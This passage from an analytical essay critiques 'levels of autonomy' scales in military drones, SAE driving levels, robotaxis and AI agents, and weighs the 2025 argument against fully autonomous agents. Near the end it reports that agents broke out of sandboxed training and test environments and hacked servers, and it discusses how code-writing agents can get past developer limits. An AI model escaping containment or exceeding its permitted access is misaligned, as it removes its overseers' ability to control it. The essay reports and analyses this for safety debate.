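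The Defense Science Board objected mainly to using levels as a development roadmap in which each level is a milestone. It thought that most of these roadmaps relied on popular versions of Thomas Sheridan's early work and misunderstood it. Sheridan wanted a vocabulary for describing how a person and a computer share the work at a given moment in a mission. Planners often treated the levels as stages of increasing difficulty and assumed that a vehicle operates at one level throughout. But a drone might hold its course automatically while a person studies the camera images and decides where to look next, and a few minutes later they may divide the work differently. The Board concluded that a system can be at several levels at once.

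The board also thought that these roadmaps led to worse machines. When the milestones are things the computer can do, engineers concentrate on the computer and neglect how well it works with its operators. The board said this produced "brittle" designs, which cope badly with unforeseen conditions and need extra staff to fill the gaps. This is a version of step 3 of the critique, that ladders influence what gets built. The board's opinion deserves some weight because it had reviewed many military studies of levels and watched the services spend time and money on definitions. But in discussing levels, it does not trace any particular vehicle's faults to a roadmap. Its agreement with Bradshaw and colleagues is also not entirely independent, because it cites earlier work by Woods.

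The board proposed that instead of using levels, designers ask which people in the chain of command a function helps, how the division of work changes during a mission, and what the design trades away. For example, a computer that finds the best plan for expected conditions may be worse at coping with surprises. The Pentagon seems to have accepted at least some of this advice, since Schuette's 2017 briefing, *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, repeats the three-part framework.

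The board accepted that autonomy comes in degrees, and described a continuum from complete human control to a computer that performs many functions under high-level supervision. The continuum excludes machines without any supervision because the board held that people supervise every system to some degree. In its view, no machine is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is. It worried that talk of levels made commanders think machines could be fully autonomous and fear that nobody would control them. Unlike the endpoint critique, which holds that ladders make people too keen on full autonomy, the board thought they could discourage useful automation.

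### Autonomy as a missing confirmation step

In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) make a legal version of the objection. They compare eleven official and commercial definitions of agentic AI, or of AI generally, with the technical documentation of six developers. They consider the "levels of autonomy" fallacy a recurring error. The EU's AI Act refers to systems with "varying levels of autonomy", and the US standards agency NIST describes arrangements that range from fully autonomous to fully manual. They object that such wording puts an ordinary chatbot and an AI agent on the same spectrum, as if they differed only in how much a person is present.

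Osmond and Jego argue that the real difference is in the software. A language model only produces text. To make an agent, a developer puts the model inside a loop. The surrounding program reads the model's text as a command, such as to search a database or send an email, and carries it out. It then adds the result to the model's input and repeats the process until it meets a stopping condition. On this account, autonomy is "the absence of a human confirmation step" between the text and the action. They therefore want regulators to examine which tools and data a developer has given an agent, and which safeguards surround them.

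This advice is useful, but Osmond and Jego's argument that autonomy has no degrees is weaker. They test whether a system runs in a loop and whether it acts without confirmation, and these tests can give different answers. A coding agent that asks permission before every command passes the first test but fails the second. Developers can also require confirmation for payments but not for searches. Each action either needs confirmation or does not, but one agent can take many more kinds of action without confirmation than another, so autonomy still has degrees. Permission scales for AI agents rely on this difference. Osmond and Jego also use degrees when they call some systems "highly agentic" and warn that regulators may overlook "Level 3" agents.

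Their view appears to conflict with that of Bradshaw and colleagues, whose two axes both run from low to high. But a confirmation step affects only self-directedness, which Osmond and Jego also distinguish from capability. They point out that a very advanced model has no agency if it only answers in text, while an older, smaller one is highly agentic if it runs in a loop and can change a database. The smaller model might well belong in the over-trust corner of the chart above. The two accounts are compatible if one applies the confirmation test to each action separately.

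Osmond and Jego disagree with Bradshaw and colleagues about where to look for autonomy. Osmond and Jego look at the code and the permissions. Bradshaw and colleagues deny that autonomy is a discrete part of a machine and look at how the machine, the work and the situation interact. The difference matters when, for example, a program asks for confirmation and its user clicks "yes" two hundred times a day without reading. Someone who inspected the code would conclude that a person was in control, but someone who watched the user at work would probably disagree.

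The legal argument does little to support the endpoint critique. The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" includes no numbered steps or ranking. A company can also treat a yes-or-no property as a goal as easily as it can a level, for instance by announcing that its agent no longer needs anyone's approval.

### Levels as a designer's options

Researchers who use levels had answered part of this objection before Bradshaw and colleagues wrote. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work that machines can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. A designer could choose a different level for each. For example, an air traffic system might collect and analyse radar data with little human help but leave the decisions to the controllers. A whole system may therefore have no single level. The levels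 are also options for the designer, and the highest is not necessarily the best choice for any function.

In 2018, the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a debate about whether such schemes help designers. David Kaber, an engineer who had long worked on levels of automation, wrote the opening article, and other specialists replied. As Jamieson and Skraaning describe it, Kaber conceded that experiments on levels had given conflicting results but wanted to keep the framework because it was "handy" and nobody had a suitable replacement. He proposed making it more detailed. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), Kaber again called for descriptions of how people respond to different levels, as a basis for detailed design frameworks.

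Jamieson and Skraaning thought more detail would not help, because the concept itself was probably faulty. If a level measures something real, changing it should have fairly predictable effects on the people involved. An earlier review of 18 experiments had found such effects, but only four included anyone other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning took those four, which used military personnel, air traffic controllers or airline pilots, and added their own study of licensed nuclear plant operators. They listed fifteen correlations between the degree of automation and performance, workload or awareness of the situation, and twelve were zero.

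This result is weaker evidence than it seems because the method counted two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. A zero may therefore mean only that a study was too small to detect an effect. Jamieson and Skraaning also have doubts about the method, and they allow that levels may predict performance in simple work. Their evidence shows that nobody should rely on a level number to predict how a nuclear control room will perform, but not that the number is meaningless.

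They also report a less formal test from a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling. A software architect from Schlumberger explained two well-known sets of levels and asked whether anyone there found the concept useful, and nobody said yes.

Sheridan and Verplank's scale started the tradition, but Sheridan himself argued that a science of dividing work between people and automation "may be an unachievable objective" (quoted in EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*). He expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error". If he is right, a taxonomy can help designers discuss their choices but can't determine them, let alone show that the top level is the right one.

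Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the approach and argues that simpler or more elaborate versions of it could meet some of Kaber's concerns. He presents it as a model of trade-offs in which, broadly, more automation improves performance and reduces workload when all goes well, but leaves people less able to cope when the automation fails. This trade-off gives someone who uses levels in this way a reason to stop before the highest one.

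### Coarse or biased

Most of the evidence here shows that a single scale loses detail, not that the loss consistently favours more autonomy. A single number can hide that people have given a machine too much freedom, but it can also hide that they are holding a capable machine back. The airlines gave up their levels because pilots were using automation in combinations that the levels didn't fit, not because the levels had led to too much automation.

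However, the scales consistently record what a machine takes over and mostly leave out whether it explains its actions, coordinates with people and leaves them with work they can do well. This omission does no harm if a level only describes a machine. But if managers use levels to measure progress, as in the roadmaps that the Defense Science Board criticised, improvements in these areas don't count, which makes the scale biased as well as coarse.

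Coarseness may also make the top level look clearer than it is. Kaliardos notes that the difficulties with levels tend to lie in the middle, where categories such as "supervisory control" can cover almost anything. The two ends are comparatively easy to define for a single function, because either a person does all of it or the machine does. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that no machine or person is competent in every task and situation, so "full autonomy" describes almost nothing when it is extended from a single function to a whole aircraft or a whole job. Critics who accept this argument can't also say that ladders lead towards a definite place, but they could more accurately say that a number at the top of a scale makes a vague ambition look definite.

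## Whether ladders influence what gets built

A goal can attract money and engineers even if it only looks well defined. Step 3 of the critique depends on finding decisions that a ladder changed. Driving is the best place to look because companies and regulators have had the SAE levels since 2014, which is long enough to see who followed them.

### The level above the German scheme

The social researchers Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe criticised the SAE levels of driving automation in 2020, after three years of working with and interviewing developers of self-driving cars. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) summarises their complaint that the levels imply that automation grows in a straight line, that it directly replaces human work, and that more of it is better.

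Stayton and Stilgoe begin with the origin of Level 5. At the top level of the 2013 German scheme, called "full automation", the car did all the driving within certain limits, detected when it was approaching them, and brought itself to a safe state. The SAE committee renamed this level "high automation" and added an unlimited level above it. SAE International lists among its other changes to the German scheme distinctions that allow "a step-wise progression through the levels". The international association of carmakers then added a sixth level to its own version, so the SAE ladder certainly influenced other ladders.

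After this change, a car that drove itself well within one city ranked one level below the top. Stayton and Stilgoe think nobody can reach Level 5, but they report that people often treated it as the obvious final goal. Every real system depends on some conditions, and a car that can handle Phoenix would be unable to drive in Rome or New Delhi.

They also think the ladder's direction affects what engineers work on. The levels rank cars by how much they do for themselves, which favours sensors, data and on-board computing over connections between vehicles, detailed maps and roads equipped for automated traffic. In J3016, these would all come under operating conditions, which each manufacturer fills in for itself. As a result, Level 4 covers systems as different as Waymo's minivans on public roads in Arizona and slow shuttles with their own infrastructure at Heathrow Airport.

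The history is accurate, but there are more innocent explanations for Level 5. In Robohub's *NHTSA/SAE’s “levels” of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths* (2018), Brad Templeton, a consultant who had worked on Google's self-driving car, says he thinks Level 5 exists to remind people that Level 4 cars don't go everywhere. SAE International's explanation is that only a Level 5 car could give someone who can't drive all the journeys that an ordinary car gives a driver.

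But the committee also made Level 5 easier to reach. A car that can drive on every road in the United States still qualifies if only the law or the lack of a business case keeps it out of Canada. SAE International explains that the literal requirement "might otherwise be impossible to achieve". A level that served only as a contrast wouldn't need to be achievable, so the change slightly favours the critics.

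The claim about roads and infrastructure is weaker. A company can put sensors on its own cars but can't rebuild a city's streets, so it would probably concentrate on the car even without numbered levels. Detailed maps are also a poor example of something developers neglected. Templeton wrote in 2018 that driverless cars follow their maps and use lane markings as only one clue to where they are.

### A disclaimer and a plus sign

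In 2018, SAE International added a statement to J3016 that the levels are "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers name the levels without putting them in order. Templeton recalls that the second edition already told readers, partly at his request, not to treat the numbers as an ordering.

The 2021 edition keeps the statement as a heading above its denial that the levels imply relative merit or an order of deployment. The heading goes further than the denial. SAE International can reasonably deny that the levels are a ranking of merit or a timetable, but they plainly have an order, which their numbers reflect.

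Stayton and Stilgoe think the disclaimer fails because it contradicts what people ordinarily expect of numbered categories, and they note that people went on using the levels as before. Researchers, for example, were surprised to find that Level 3 might be harder to build than Level 4, so they must have expected difficulty to rise with the number. Level 3 is hard because the car has to hand control back to someone who may have stopped paying attention.

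Advertising provides another sign. Kim and colleagues show that the suppliers ZF and Mobileye promote driver assistance as "Level 2+", a label that makes sense only on an ordered scale. J3016 forbids qualified and fractional levels, but the standard is voluntary. The label is good evidence for step 2 of the critique but weaker evidence for step 3, because companies may only be using it to describe products they would have built anyway.

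A less noticed rule in J3016 may matter more than the disclaimer. A feature's level depends on what its makers intend the production version to do, so SAE International counts a prototype as Level 4 even if a test driver has to supervise it and sometimes take over. This makes some sense, because the test driver is temporary, but it also means a company can have a "Level 4" car long before it has one that anyone would leave unsupervised. Stayton and Stilgoe preferred to count such a car as Level 3 at most, and worried that talk of its future abilities would distract people from the risks of testing it.

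The September 2026 revision of J3016 partly addresses the critique. SAE International kept the numbers from 0 to 5 but replaced the short names. Level 2 changed from "partial driving automation" to driver support for steering and speed, with continual supervision by the driver. Level 5 changed from "full driving automation" to automated driving in all conditions in which humans can drive. The old terms "partial" and "full" compared each level with complete automation, while the new wording mostly describes who does what and where. SAE International says it made the change to help people understand the differences between levels.

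### What companies do with the levels

SAE International wanted J3016 to have some influence. The 2021 edition is meant to be descriptive, but its stated purposes include helping people write laws and technical requirements. A later SAE publication, *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), credits the standard with helping driving automation evolve, at first by giving engineers common terms. This affects what gets built, but not in the way critics allege, because a shared vocabulary is as useful to people who want to keep the driver as to those who want to remove the driver.

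In 2023, Kim and colleagues held a three-hour workshop on how people use the levels, with seven experts from universities, public bodies and the car industry. The experts worked in groups representing drivers, manufacturers and policymakers, and described how each would use a classification. They thought a manufacturer might use levels in early meetings to set goals for a new model, because a level quickly conveys the desired image of the car and roughly what technology it needs. Once development begins, the engineers define and discuss particular features instead. Policymakers make a similar change when they move from explaining automation to drafting rules.

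This would mean that the levels influence a company when it chooses its goal, as the critique requires. But the workshop produced general scenarios, and its participants didn't identify a car that would have been different without the levels. Kim and colleagues still conclude that taxonomies are "instrumental in shaping the technological future", but an afternoon workshop with seven people couldn't establish that.

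The most serious accusation concerns Level 2, where the driver still has to supervise. *Unsafe At Any Level*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, begins with Walter Huang, who died in March 2018 when his Tesla hit a highway barrier in California. The article blames the SAE levels for both the design of such cars and the crashes. Under Level 2, engineers automate what they can and leave the rest to the driver. This includes monitoring the car for long periods, and researchers have known since the 1950s that people are bad at such monitoring. When the car reaches its limits, the driver has to take over at once, and the design isn't guaranteed to help.

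The article presents strong evidence that this is a bad way to divide the work, but much less that the levels caused anyone to divide it this way. One of its sources suggests another origin. In 1989 an airline industry task force described the 1970s and early 1980s as a time when people in aviation considered it appropriate to automate as much as possible, so designers had the habit decades before J3016. The levels may have made the habit look respectable, and SAE International could have done more to discourage it, but these are less serious criticisms than saying the levels caused it.

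This charge also differs from the endpoint critique, because a company that sells a Level 2 car and expects the driver to watch the road has not removed the person. Templeton connects the two by suggesting that some Tesla drivers stopped paying attention because they imagined they had "almost a robocar". In his view, the levels played a small but real part in the deaths because they presented driver assistance as an early form of self-driving. He offers this as an opinion, and he also blames carmakers who wanted the public to think they were keeping up with Google.

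### A route that some companies ignored

Templeton shows that companies did not start at the bottom of the ladder and work up, as they would have if it had set the route. By his account, the first automated vehicle on commercial sale was the Navia, a slow shuttle with no passenger controls, which would count as Level 4. Tesla's Level 2 Autopilot came later and used entirely different technology, and Audi's Level 3 system for traffic jams came later still. Prototypes had already completed driverless races organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in 2005 and 2007, when the only signal teams could send to their cars was an order to abandon the race.

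Templeton also writes that established carmakers already had experts in driver assistance, and many of them loved the idea of a progression through the levels because it meant they were on the right course. Almost all the companies outside the car industry disregarded it and began with driverless cars. It is hard to attribute the carmakers' gradual approach to the ladder, because they had chosen that approach before they welcomed a chart that seemed to justify it.

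The disagreement about the route has continued. In August 2026 Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that grew out of Google's project, called the plan to turn driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit", a peak that looks like the top until the climber reaches it and sees the real one beyond. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reads the phrase as an attack on Tesla, which Waymo did not name. Tesla is probably the clearest case of a company climbing the ladder step by step. But it sells cars to the public and can charge for each improvement, which is reason enough to proceed in steps even without the ladder.

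Two companies familiar with the same ladder have therefore taken opposite approaches, which is strong evidence against the idea that the ladder determines the approach. It is weaker evidence on whether the ladder influences the goal, because both companies want a car that needs no driver.

### Driverless services without Level 5

In 2017, John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told conference audiences that fully self-driving cars had arrived. In 2018 he said he wasn't sure that anyone would ever achieve Level 5. He thought even considering it was slightly silly, because autonomy would always have some constraint. That same year, Templeton wrote that nobody really planned to build a Level 5 car, because the last few roads would cost a great deal to cover and bring in little money.

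Waymo's growth since then fits both remarks. Its driverless service reached 14 cities in September 2026, when it opened to customers in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October the company announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). By mid-November it was operating in 15 cities and selling more than 500,000 rides a week, according to the Chinese technology outlet 网易科技 (2026, *自动驾驶，还没有赢家*, "Self-driving has no winner yet").

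Each of these cars works only inside a mapped area that the company has chosen to serve. Under the SAE definitions, Waymo was at Level 4 when it served part of one city, and it is still at Level 4 now. Expanding the service area is the growth that matters most to passengers, but it doesn't change the level. For this reason, Stayton and Stilgoe argued that people should ask about the conditions in which a system works and pay less attention to its level.

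Tesla is the most likely exception to the retreat from Level 5, since it hopes to improve a system it already sells to drivers nationwide until the cars can drive without them. Yet its taxi service is also spreading city by city (网易科技 reports its arrival in Miami in November), so neither company's expansion depends on a car that can go anywhere.

The industry put Level 5 at the top of its ladder and then built its business on Level 4, which seems to refute the critique. But companies also changed what they meant by full autonomy. On 14 October, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could now use Waymo's app, and invited them to hail "a fully autonomous ride". SAE International considers it incorrect to describe a Level 4 vehicle that stays within a particular city centre as "fully automated". In ordinary use, "full" has come to mean that nobody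 in the car has to drive.

A critic can therefore make the same argument without Level 5. The goal of a driverless car attracted the money, and the industry has reached that goal in some places. It is still unclear whether the ladder had anything to do with this.

### Mindell's forecast

David Mindell, a historian of engineering at MIT and a pilot, denied in 2015 that useful machines were heading towards full autonomy. In MIT News' *Robots and us*, he accepts that the idea may be valuable as a guide for research, but says that when automated systems get into the real world, "that's not the direction they head".

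Mindell relied on about forty years of examples, mostly from dangerous places. Engineers had expected undersea vehicles to become fully automatic, but better communications made full automation less useful, because a vehicle in even slight contact with people does more valuable work. NASA first expected astronauts to be passengers on its moon missions, but they took part in the landings, and the computer gave them finer control. In an interview with IEEE Spectrum, Mindell added that Soviet spacecraft of the period were more automated than American ones mainly because their computers were less advanced. He concluded that the most automated machine is not necessarily the most advanced, and that designers should aim for a "perfect five", the middle of Sheridan's ten-level scale.

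Mindell applied this to cars and made predictions that people can now check. He told IEEE Spectrum that fully autonomous vehicles would appear in niches with well-controlled conditions, such as Disney World, college campuses, military bases and centres for elderly people. He also predicted that Google's fully driverless approach would not be the most successful, partly because people would be uncomfortable handing their driving to "a big, opaque corporation".

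The prediction about niches was wrong. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports state data showing 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. The rides were on public streets, among other people's cars, and many passengers were evidently comfortable enough to pay for them. Hubbard also reports that Waymo now drives nearly half its miles without a passenger, so the record doesn't settle whether the approach is the most successful commercially. Mindell's question about whether anyone had shown that driverless cars are safer belongs to step 4.

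Mindell was right that autonomy would remain limited by place and conditions, as Krafcik also said three years later. Mindell may also have been partly right that people would stay "somewhere in the network". J3016 has terms for people who dispatch driverless vehicles and for people who assist them from a distance, so a car without a driver may still have people looking after it. But Mindell expected people to keep driving, and in driverless services they don't.

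Mindell's mistake probably came from his choice of examples. Moon landings are rare and cost so much that the astronauts' pay hardly matters. On an airliner, a hundred or more passengers share the cost of the pilots. A taxi driver often carries one passenger at a time, so the driver's wages make up a large part of the fare. Removing the person saves a far larger share of the cost in a taxi than in Mindell's other cases, and taxis are where companies have done it.

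This comparison also bears on step 3. Aviation has had levels of automation for decades, and some airlines wrote them into cockpit policy before dropping them, yet airliners still carry pilots. Driving also has a ladder, and some taxis no longer have drivers. Since both industries have ladders, having one doesn't explain the difference. The cost of employing a pilot or driver explains at least part of it. The industries also differ in regulation and in how hard the work is to automate, so this isn't a controlled test.

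### Unaided work as a measure of AI

AI agents have a much shorter record than cars, but their developers often measure them by their autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang noted that standard benchmarks score whether an agent finishes a task by itself. OpenAI now measures its own research in a similar way. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which it published on 18 November 2026, estimates how often its agents completed tasks from its researchers without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate was 46% in October, up from 23% in March. Agents completed 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% in writing the code that serves models to users.

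OpenAI also has a target date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, which it lists among its main goals. In September 2026 it announced that it had met an earlier goal, an "automated research intern". The two goals form a short ladder with job titles instead of numbers. An intern normally needs supervision and hopes to become a researcher, so the titles suggest an upward career path. The goals do not correspond to the five levels that OpenAI showed its staff in 2024.

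Measuring unaided work can favour the wrong design. Suppose a laboratory gives two agents the same hundred tasks. Agent A finishes 46 alone and produces nothing useful on the rest. Agent B finishes 40 alone, but 90 if it can ask a researcher one short question per task. A score for unaided completion puts A ahead, although most researchers would rather work with B. If managers reward engineers for that score, the engineers have a reason to build A.

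Evaluators have a good reason, however, to test agents without human help even if they don't want agents to replace people. When a researcher helps with a task, it is hard to tell how much of the result is the agent's work. Leaving the researcher out is the simplest way to isolate what the agent can do. Schools similarly test pupils alone without expecting them to work alone throughout their careers.

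The yardstick therefore shows that AI companies measure autonomy and that OpenAI openly pursues it. It doesn't show that a ladder led them to do so. An unaided-completion score has no levels, and a company could use one without having seen an autonomy ladder. At most, using one may encourage use of the other, since a rising score is easy to describe as progress towards a ladder's top level.

### The question of cause

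The same decisions have several other explanations. One is wages, which matter in research and office work as well as in taxis. A company that sells software for employees to use competes for part of the software budget, while a company that replaces the employees' work can also compete for their salaries. Investors can understand this incentive without an autonomy ladder.

Customers also want some of these products. Compton reports that tens of thousands of people had signed up for Waymo's service in its three newest cities before it opened to them. In Waymo's announcement, the head of a foundation for older people in San Diego says that transport keeps them independent. SAE International gave the same need as its reason for distinguishing Level 5, and people had that need before the levels existed. Waymo chose the quotation for publicity, so the sign-ups are stronger evidence of demand.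 Inside OpenAI, the median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which suggests that the agents are useful to the people who work with them.

Rising capability may explain most of the recent change in AI, including the doubling in OpenAI's figures. People who get better results from an agent tend to give it more to do and check it less, whatever they think about autonomy levels. An outside observer would see the same behavior at a company that was following a ladder.

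The idea of full autonomy is also older than the ladders. Mindell calls it "a 20th-century narrative" that came from industrial mechanisation and was reinforced by science fiction. London's Docklands Light Railway, which Stayton and Stilgoe mention, has run without drivers on board since 1987, long before the SAE levels existed. If engineers and investors already believed in full autonomy, they may have drawn ladders to fit that belief. The ladders would then be more a result of the belief than its source, although they could still spread it to people who didn't already hold it.

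Ladders could still have an influence even if all these explanations are correct. However capable a system becomes, someone still has to decide how much autonomy to allow it. Wages explain why a company might want to replace a worker, but not why a hospital or a public laboratory would measure progress by autonomy. A ladder could have the most effect in organisations like these, where managers have no market price to help them judge which system is better. It could also affect prototypes and research budgets more than finished products. Mindell thought robotics research still treated full autonomy as the ultimate goal, even though he believed the machines in use had developed in a different direction.

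The best evidence that ladders influence what gets built is still the testimony of people who watched the decisions. The Defense Science Board, for example, complained about military roadmaps, but it did not trace any particular machine's faults to them. Templeton thought the levels would affect product development once people had them in mind, but his history is mostly about companies that ignored their order.

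No published study appears to have isolated the effect of an autonomy ladder on designers, buyers or investors. Such a study would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give product teams the same brief and the same AI model, then describe the possible designs as Levels 1 to 5 to half the teams and as five unnumbered roles, in random order, to the other half. If the teams shown the numbered levels proposed more autonomous products, or spent less on tools for supervision, the ladder would have caused the difference. Similar experiments could test which system hospital managers would buy or which company investors would fund.

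The new edition of J3016 changes the names of the levels but keeps the numbers, which allows a rougher test outside the laboratory. Researchers could compare what carmakers promise, and what buyers think they are getting, before and after September 2026. If the harm came from the old names, the promises should become more modest as companies adopt the new wording. If companies still use "Level 2+", the harm probably comes more from the numbers or from the companies' marketing.

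## The 2025 case against fully autonomous agents

Step 4 of the critique is that full autonomy is not, in general, a good destination. This matters even if nobody settles step 3, because companies are pursuing full autonomy whether or not ladders gave them the idea. Later papers keep citing one argument for step 4, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, which Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli published in February 2025. They wrote it at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Mitchell and colleagues drew up their own ladder to specify which systems they think nobody should build, and they don't accuse ladders of making full autonomy look natural.

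### A ladder of control

The ladder ranks software by how far an AI model's output determines what the rest of the program does. A month earlier, the same four authors had published a version that states what the developer and the system each control, in Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025). In the table, a function is a piece of code that does one job, such as searching a database.

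| Level | What the model's output does | What the developer controls | What the system controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Has no effect on the program's flow | Which functions exist and when they run | Nothing |
| Router | Chooses between paths in the program | Which functions exist | When each one runs |
| Tool call | Determines how a function runs | Which functions exist and when they run | How they run |
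| Multi-step agent | Decides whether to continue and what to do next | Which high-level functions exist | Which ones run, when and how |
| Fully autonomous agent | Creates and runs new code | The definition of the high-level functions | All possible functions and when they run |

A shop could use a model to handle customers' emails at five levels of autonomy. A simple processor prints a summary of each email for the staff. A router sends complaints down one path and orders down another. With a tool call, the program always searches the order database at the same point, and the model supplies the search terms. A multi-step agent looks up the order, checks the stock, drafts a reply and decides when it has finished. If a customer sends an invoice in an unfamiliar format, a fully autonomous agent can write and immediately run a new program to read it.

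The router and tool-call levels have no natural order, because a router controls only when functions run and a tool call controls only how they run. The table also compares the system with its developer and leaves out the end user, who could watch every step of a fully autonomous agent or never check on a multi-step one.

Mitchell and colleagues adapted the ladder from smolagents, Hugging Face's software for building agents. The ladder in the *smolagents documentation* also has code-writing at the top, but that level is called "Code Agents", which describes the software without implying that it is independent of people.

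### Fourteen values

To assess the levels, Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about AI agents from research papers and product marketing, and sorted them under 14 values, such as privacy and efficiency. For most values, they describe a possible benefit and a risk, and judge what happens as autonomy rises. They mark some risks as inherent, because they come from the underlying model and exist at every level, and some as amplified by autonomy. They mark an effect as mixed if more autonomy could bring more benefit, more risk or both. A value can have more than one of these markings.

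| Effect of more autonomy | Also an inherent risk | Not marked as inherent |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifies the risk | Accuracy, consistency, humanlikeness, trust, truthfulness | Flexibility, privacy, safety, security |
| Mixed | Equity, sustainability | Assistiveness, efficiency, relevance |

Efficiency is a mixed case because an accurate agent saves people more time as it takes on more kinds of task, but an inaccurate one can make a chain of mistakes that takes longer to fix than the original work would have taken. Humanlikeness is an inherent risk because even a simple chatbot can seem human enough for someone to become dependent on it.

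Nine values therefore count against autonomy and five are mixed. A different list could have produced a different count from the same evidence, because accuracy, truthfulness and consistency overlap a good deal, as do safety and security. In the paper's main text, equity is mixed and humanlikeness is a growing risk, but the appendix table reverses the two. This inconsistency is understandable because the markings are judgements rather than measurements.

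The argument that the authors build on these judgements has four premises:

- Risks to people rise as people hand over control.
- An agent that can write and run new code can get past the limits people set.
- Full autonomy has no clear benefit.
- Partial autonomy offers a better balance of benefit and risk.

They conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

### Whether risk rises with autonomy

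Mitchell and colleagues support the first premise with published work and reasoning. They did not run the same agent at several levels of autonomy and count the failures. Many later writers agree, but their agreement adds little if they didn't measure anything either. For example, Lassiter and Bent say that harmful behaviour becomes more likely with autonomy, and they support this partly by citing *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), a conceptual paper which argues that a system can gain autonomy only if oversight becomes weaker or less frequent.

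*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) similarly describes the loss of human oversight as a risk that grows with the autonomy people grant. It also attributes people's weakening control to agents' greater capability and wider access to tools. These factors usually increase together, so a simple count of accidents would not show which was responsible.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), on agents that run computer networks, is more explicit about its evidence, describing its design rule that "autonomy raises failure severity" as qualitative and not an empirical measurement. Its ladder runs from a copilot that only gives advice to a controller that changes the network itself. On the low rungs, the main damage is wasted time and bad advice, while on the high rungs it is unsafe changes that people are slow to reverse and find hard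 to audit.

Lassiter and Bent's survey includes a measure, taken from Rabanser and colleagues, that suggests what a proper test would involve. It defines risk as the probability that an agent breaks a rule multiplied by the expected severity of the result. Suppose one in every 100 payments an agent attempts is forbidden, and a clerk who checks each payment catches nine out of ten of the forbidden ones. For every 1,000 payments attempted, one forbidden payment gets through. Without the clerk, ten would get through, so the risk would be ten times as high. But the company could also keep the clerk and raise the payment limit from £100 to £10,000. Each mistake could then cost up to a hundred times as much, although the agent would be no more autonomous.

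To test the premise, researchers would therefore have to keep the model, the task and the payment limit the same and change only how much a person checks. The premise will probably hold in most such tests, because a competent person with a veto will stop some mistakes. It may not hold where the person is slower or less accurate than the machine. Without these tests, nobody can say whether risk rises steadily up the ladder or jumps at one level. A ban on the top level alone makes most sense if the jump is there.

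### What new code changes

The second premise gives a reason to expect such a jump. On the first four levels, developers decide which code an agent can use, so they can prevent it from, say, contacting outside companies by not giving it a function for that. An agent that writes its own code can write the missing function. In their January article, the authors wrote that such agents would have "the ability to override all human control". In February they made the weaker claim that these agents could create security breaches their developers had not foreseen.

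The modest version is easier to defend, because a fixed list of functions is only one way to limit an agent. Developers can also run its code on a computer with no internet connection, or withhold the password to a database. An agent can write a program to send an email, but the program won't work if the computer is offline. Writing new code removes the limits that depended on a fixed list, but leaves the others in place unless the agent finds a flaw in them.

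Some agents do find flaws. *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* (Fernández-Macías, 2026) reports that around 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of isolated training and test environments between May and July 2026. They found ways to communicate with one another, reached the internet, and hacked into some of OpenAI's servers and Hugging Face, where Mitchell and colleagues wrote their warning. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* describes an agent that pursued a cybersecurity test far beyond what the researchers intended. This is much better evidence for the second premise than anyone had in February 2025. It shows that capable agents can get past limits outside their own code, even when their developers meant to keep them isolated.

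It doesn't show that writing code is the right place to draw the line. Mitchell and colleagues themselves warn about agents that operate a computer as a person would. Such an agent can delete files or use a stored credit card without setting off any alarm. Even if a developer gives it only two functions, "click" and "type", it can do most of what a person can do at that computer. It could therefore be on the fourth level and still have almost as much freedom as an agent on the fifth.

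### Benefits at the top level

The third premise, that there is "no clear benefit of fully autonomous AI agents", is the weakest as worded. The paper's own appendix lists benefits of the top level of autonomy for six of the 14 values, including potential breakthrough solutions under sustainability and full awareness of context under relevance. The premise is presumably meant to say that no benefit is clear enough to outweigh the risks. That is a reasonable position, but it depends on how much weight each value gets, and people will disagree about that.

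The paper's appendix lists "maximum possible automation" as the efficiency benefit of the top level. But more automation is simply what the top level means, and it is a benefit only if it saves time or money or does the work better. The paper rejects full autonomy yet still counts it here as an advantage in itself, which suggests how easily people assume that more automation is better.

The appendix also makes the top level look worse than its definition requires. According to its entries, a fully autonomous agent acts on fictional scenarios that nobody can verify or correct, and cannot tell truth from fiction. An agent doesn't have these flaws just because it writes and runs code. Code is often easier to check than a model's other output, because an engineer can read it, run it again and see whether it gives the same answer. The entries describe an agent that keeps no records and has no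 supervisor. Someone could build such an agent, but a fully autonomous agent could also save every program it writes for a person to inspect.

Mitchell and colleagues also address researchers who expect artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous by its nature and hope that it would help with problems such as hunger and climate change. They reply that if anyone develops it, people should always keep some level of control. This reply separates capability from permitted autonomy, as Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind do, and allows for very powerful AI.

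### Whether partial autonomy is safer

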